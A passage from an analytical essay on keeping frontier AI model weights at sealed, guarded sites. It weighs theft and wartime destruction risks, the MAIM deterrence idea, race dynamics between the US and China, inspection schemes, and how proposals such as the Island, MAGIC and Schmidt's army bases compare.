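In March 2026, strikes hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. If ordinary commercial data centres can become targets, so can a building known to hold the world's strongest model. A cloud company can move its customers' work to other buildings, but the operators of a sealed site might have deliberately kept no other copy of the model.

Storing the weights at more sites would protect against their destruction but give thieves more chances to steal them. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance per year of having its weights stolen, and a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed if war breaks out.

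| Sites holding the model | Chance per year that a thief steals it from at least one | Chance that a war destroys all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40% | almost zero |

On these made-up figures, moving the best models from ten company data centres to one sealed site would cut the risk of theft by seven-eighths. The true benefit is probably smaller, because spies who had been targeting ten sites could all target one. The last column is also too optimistic, since an enemy able to hit one site can probably hit three on the same night. An encrypted backup of the weights in a vault would be cheaper than a second data centre, though someone would have to guard the vault and the key.

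Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as evidence that a government can keep a large project secret. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the Soviet Union had spies in the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the bomb's design. The project is therefore better evidence that a government can keep a secret from the public than from a determined rival.

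Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies already. Their evidence comes largely from interviews, many of them anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check it. They describe a scenario in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, then quietly sabotages the company while Chinese developers finish the work. A sealed site would make the theft harder, but it might not make the sabotage harder, because Chinese factories make important data centre components. Harris and Harris say moving that production to the United States would take years.

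Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the vulnerability of AI projects could serve as a deterrent. They expect that any great power would try to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage through AI, perhaps with a cyberattack at first and, if that failed, by bombing the rival's data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to dominate the others. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

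The argument gives some comfort to people who worry about one country taking over the world, but it is hard to reconcile with isolation. A cyberattack is a fairly mild way to stop a project, and an air gap makes such an attack much harder. A rival that feared a sealed site might turn to bombing sooner. If the site were deep underground, even bombing might not work once it was finished, so the rival might attack during construction. Deterrence also requires each side to judge how close the other is to a decisive advantage, yet even METR, which had people inside Anthropic, could only estimate how fast the company was moving.

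### Secrecy and the race between states

Ten months after Schmidt forecast guarded computers on army bases, he warned against a national rush to build superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reports that Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks thought such an approach could backfire. The two positions are compatible, because two countries could each keep a few guarded computers without either trying to dominate the other. But a rival would find it hard to tell whether a country was only guarding its computers or seeking dominance.

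Harris and Harris envisage a data centre that uses about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a building like that from satellites, but walls and air gaps can hide what happens inside. Chinese officials would see the construction and the guards, and would have to guess the rest. Cautious officials would probably assume the worst and speed up their own project, leaving American officials just as uncertain about what China was doing.

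Speed makes safety harder. Harris and Harris accept that it may be impossible to control superintelligence, and want the project to weigh how well its control methods work against "an imperative for speed". If a test gave a worrying result and intelligence agencies reported that China was three months behind, the project's leaders would be under great pressure to carry on.

They would answer that the race has already started and that American companies are losing their secrets. If so, a sealed site could slow the race by stopping a rival from copying each advance, and a country that trusted the site's security might feel less need to hurry. But this works only until the rival develops a comparable model by itself.

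Mutual verification is a better reply because it is meant to remove the guessing. Schmidt proposed a "no-surprise rule", under which each country would tell the other before training something completely new. Nuclear powers already track and acknowledge one another's missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. He thought actual treaties with China would be very difficult, and this rule would require much less of both sides.

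A government notified of a training run would know that the run was about to start, but not how capable the model would be or what its owner would do with it. Inspectors would have to visit to learn more. They could count the chips and check whether the chips were training a new model, as in MIRI's proposed agreement. MAGIC's members would similarly check each other's enforcement of the ban.

Inspectors could also be spies. A building plan that helps them confirm there is no hidden second hall would help a saboteur too. Governments have accepted similar risks in nuclear inspections, so the problem may be manageable, but such arrangements take years to negotiate. A country that started building before negotiating would be least able to show its rival what it was doing when suspicion was greatest.

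### Which dangers depend on the design

| Proposal | Seizure of power | Public scrutiny | Theft and attack | Race between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Island | Depends on who governs it, which Hogarth left open | Outsiders have to trust the proof of safety | One heavily guarded, air-gapped target | Continues unless the major powers all join |
| MAGIC | Many countries share control, but nobody could counter a captured monopoly | Member governments have some oversight; the public sees vetted results | One site in a neutral country, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Ends among members that keep the rules |
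| Schmidt's army bases | Probably controlled by the head of government | Military secrecy | A few armed sites in each country | Continues, with advance notice of new training |
| National project | Depends on checks within one government | Overseers with security clearances | A new secure site, with exposed supply chains | Most likely to speed up |

The race between governments depends most on the design. The same building could calm rival governments if they owned it jointly, or alarm them if only one of them did. The danger that somebody seizes power depends less on the design. Officials can divide control among more people and write stricter laws, but at any sealed site a small number of people will be able to use AI systems that everyone else can't.

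Any sealed site allows hidden use and attracts thieves. Its operators can admit inspectors, but the public will always know less about a model it can't use. Good guards can make theft less likely, but the weights will be worth stealing as long as they are better than anything available outside.

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Admitting inspectors from many countries reassures rivals and makes a coup harder, but each inspector is another person whom a spy agency could recruit. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate groups, under threat of prison if they reveal secrets. That would protect the weights, but it would discourage a scientist who noticed someone misusing them from reporting it.
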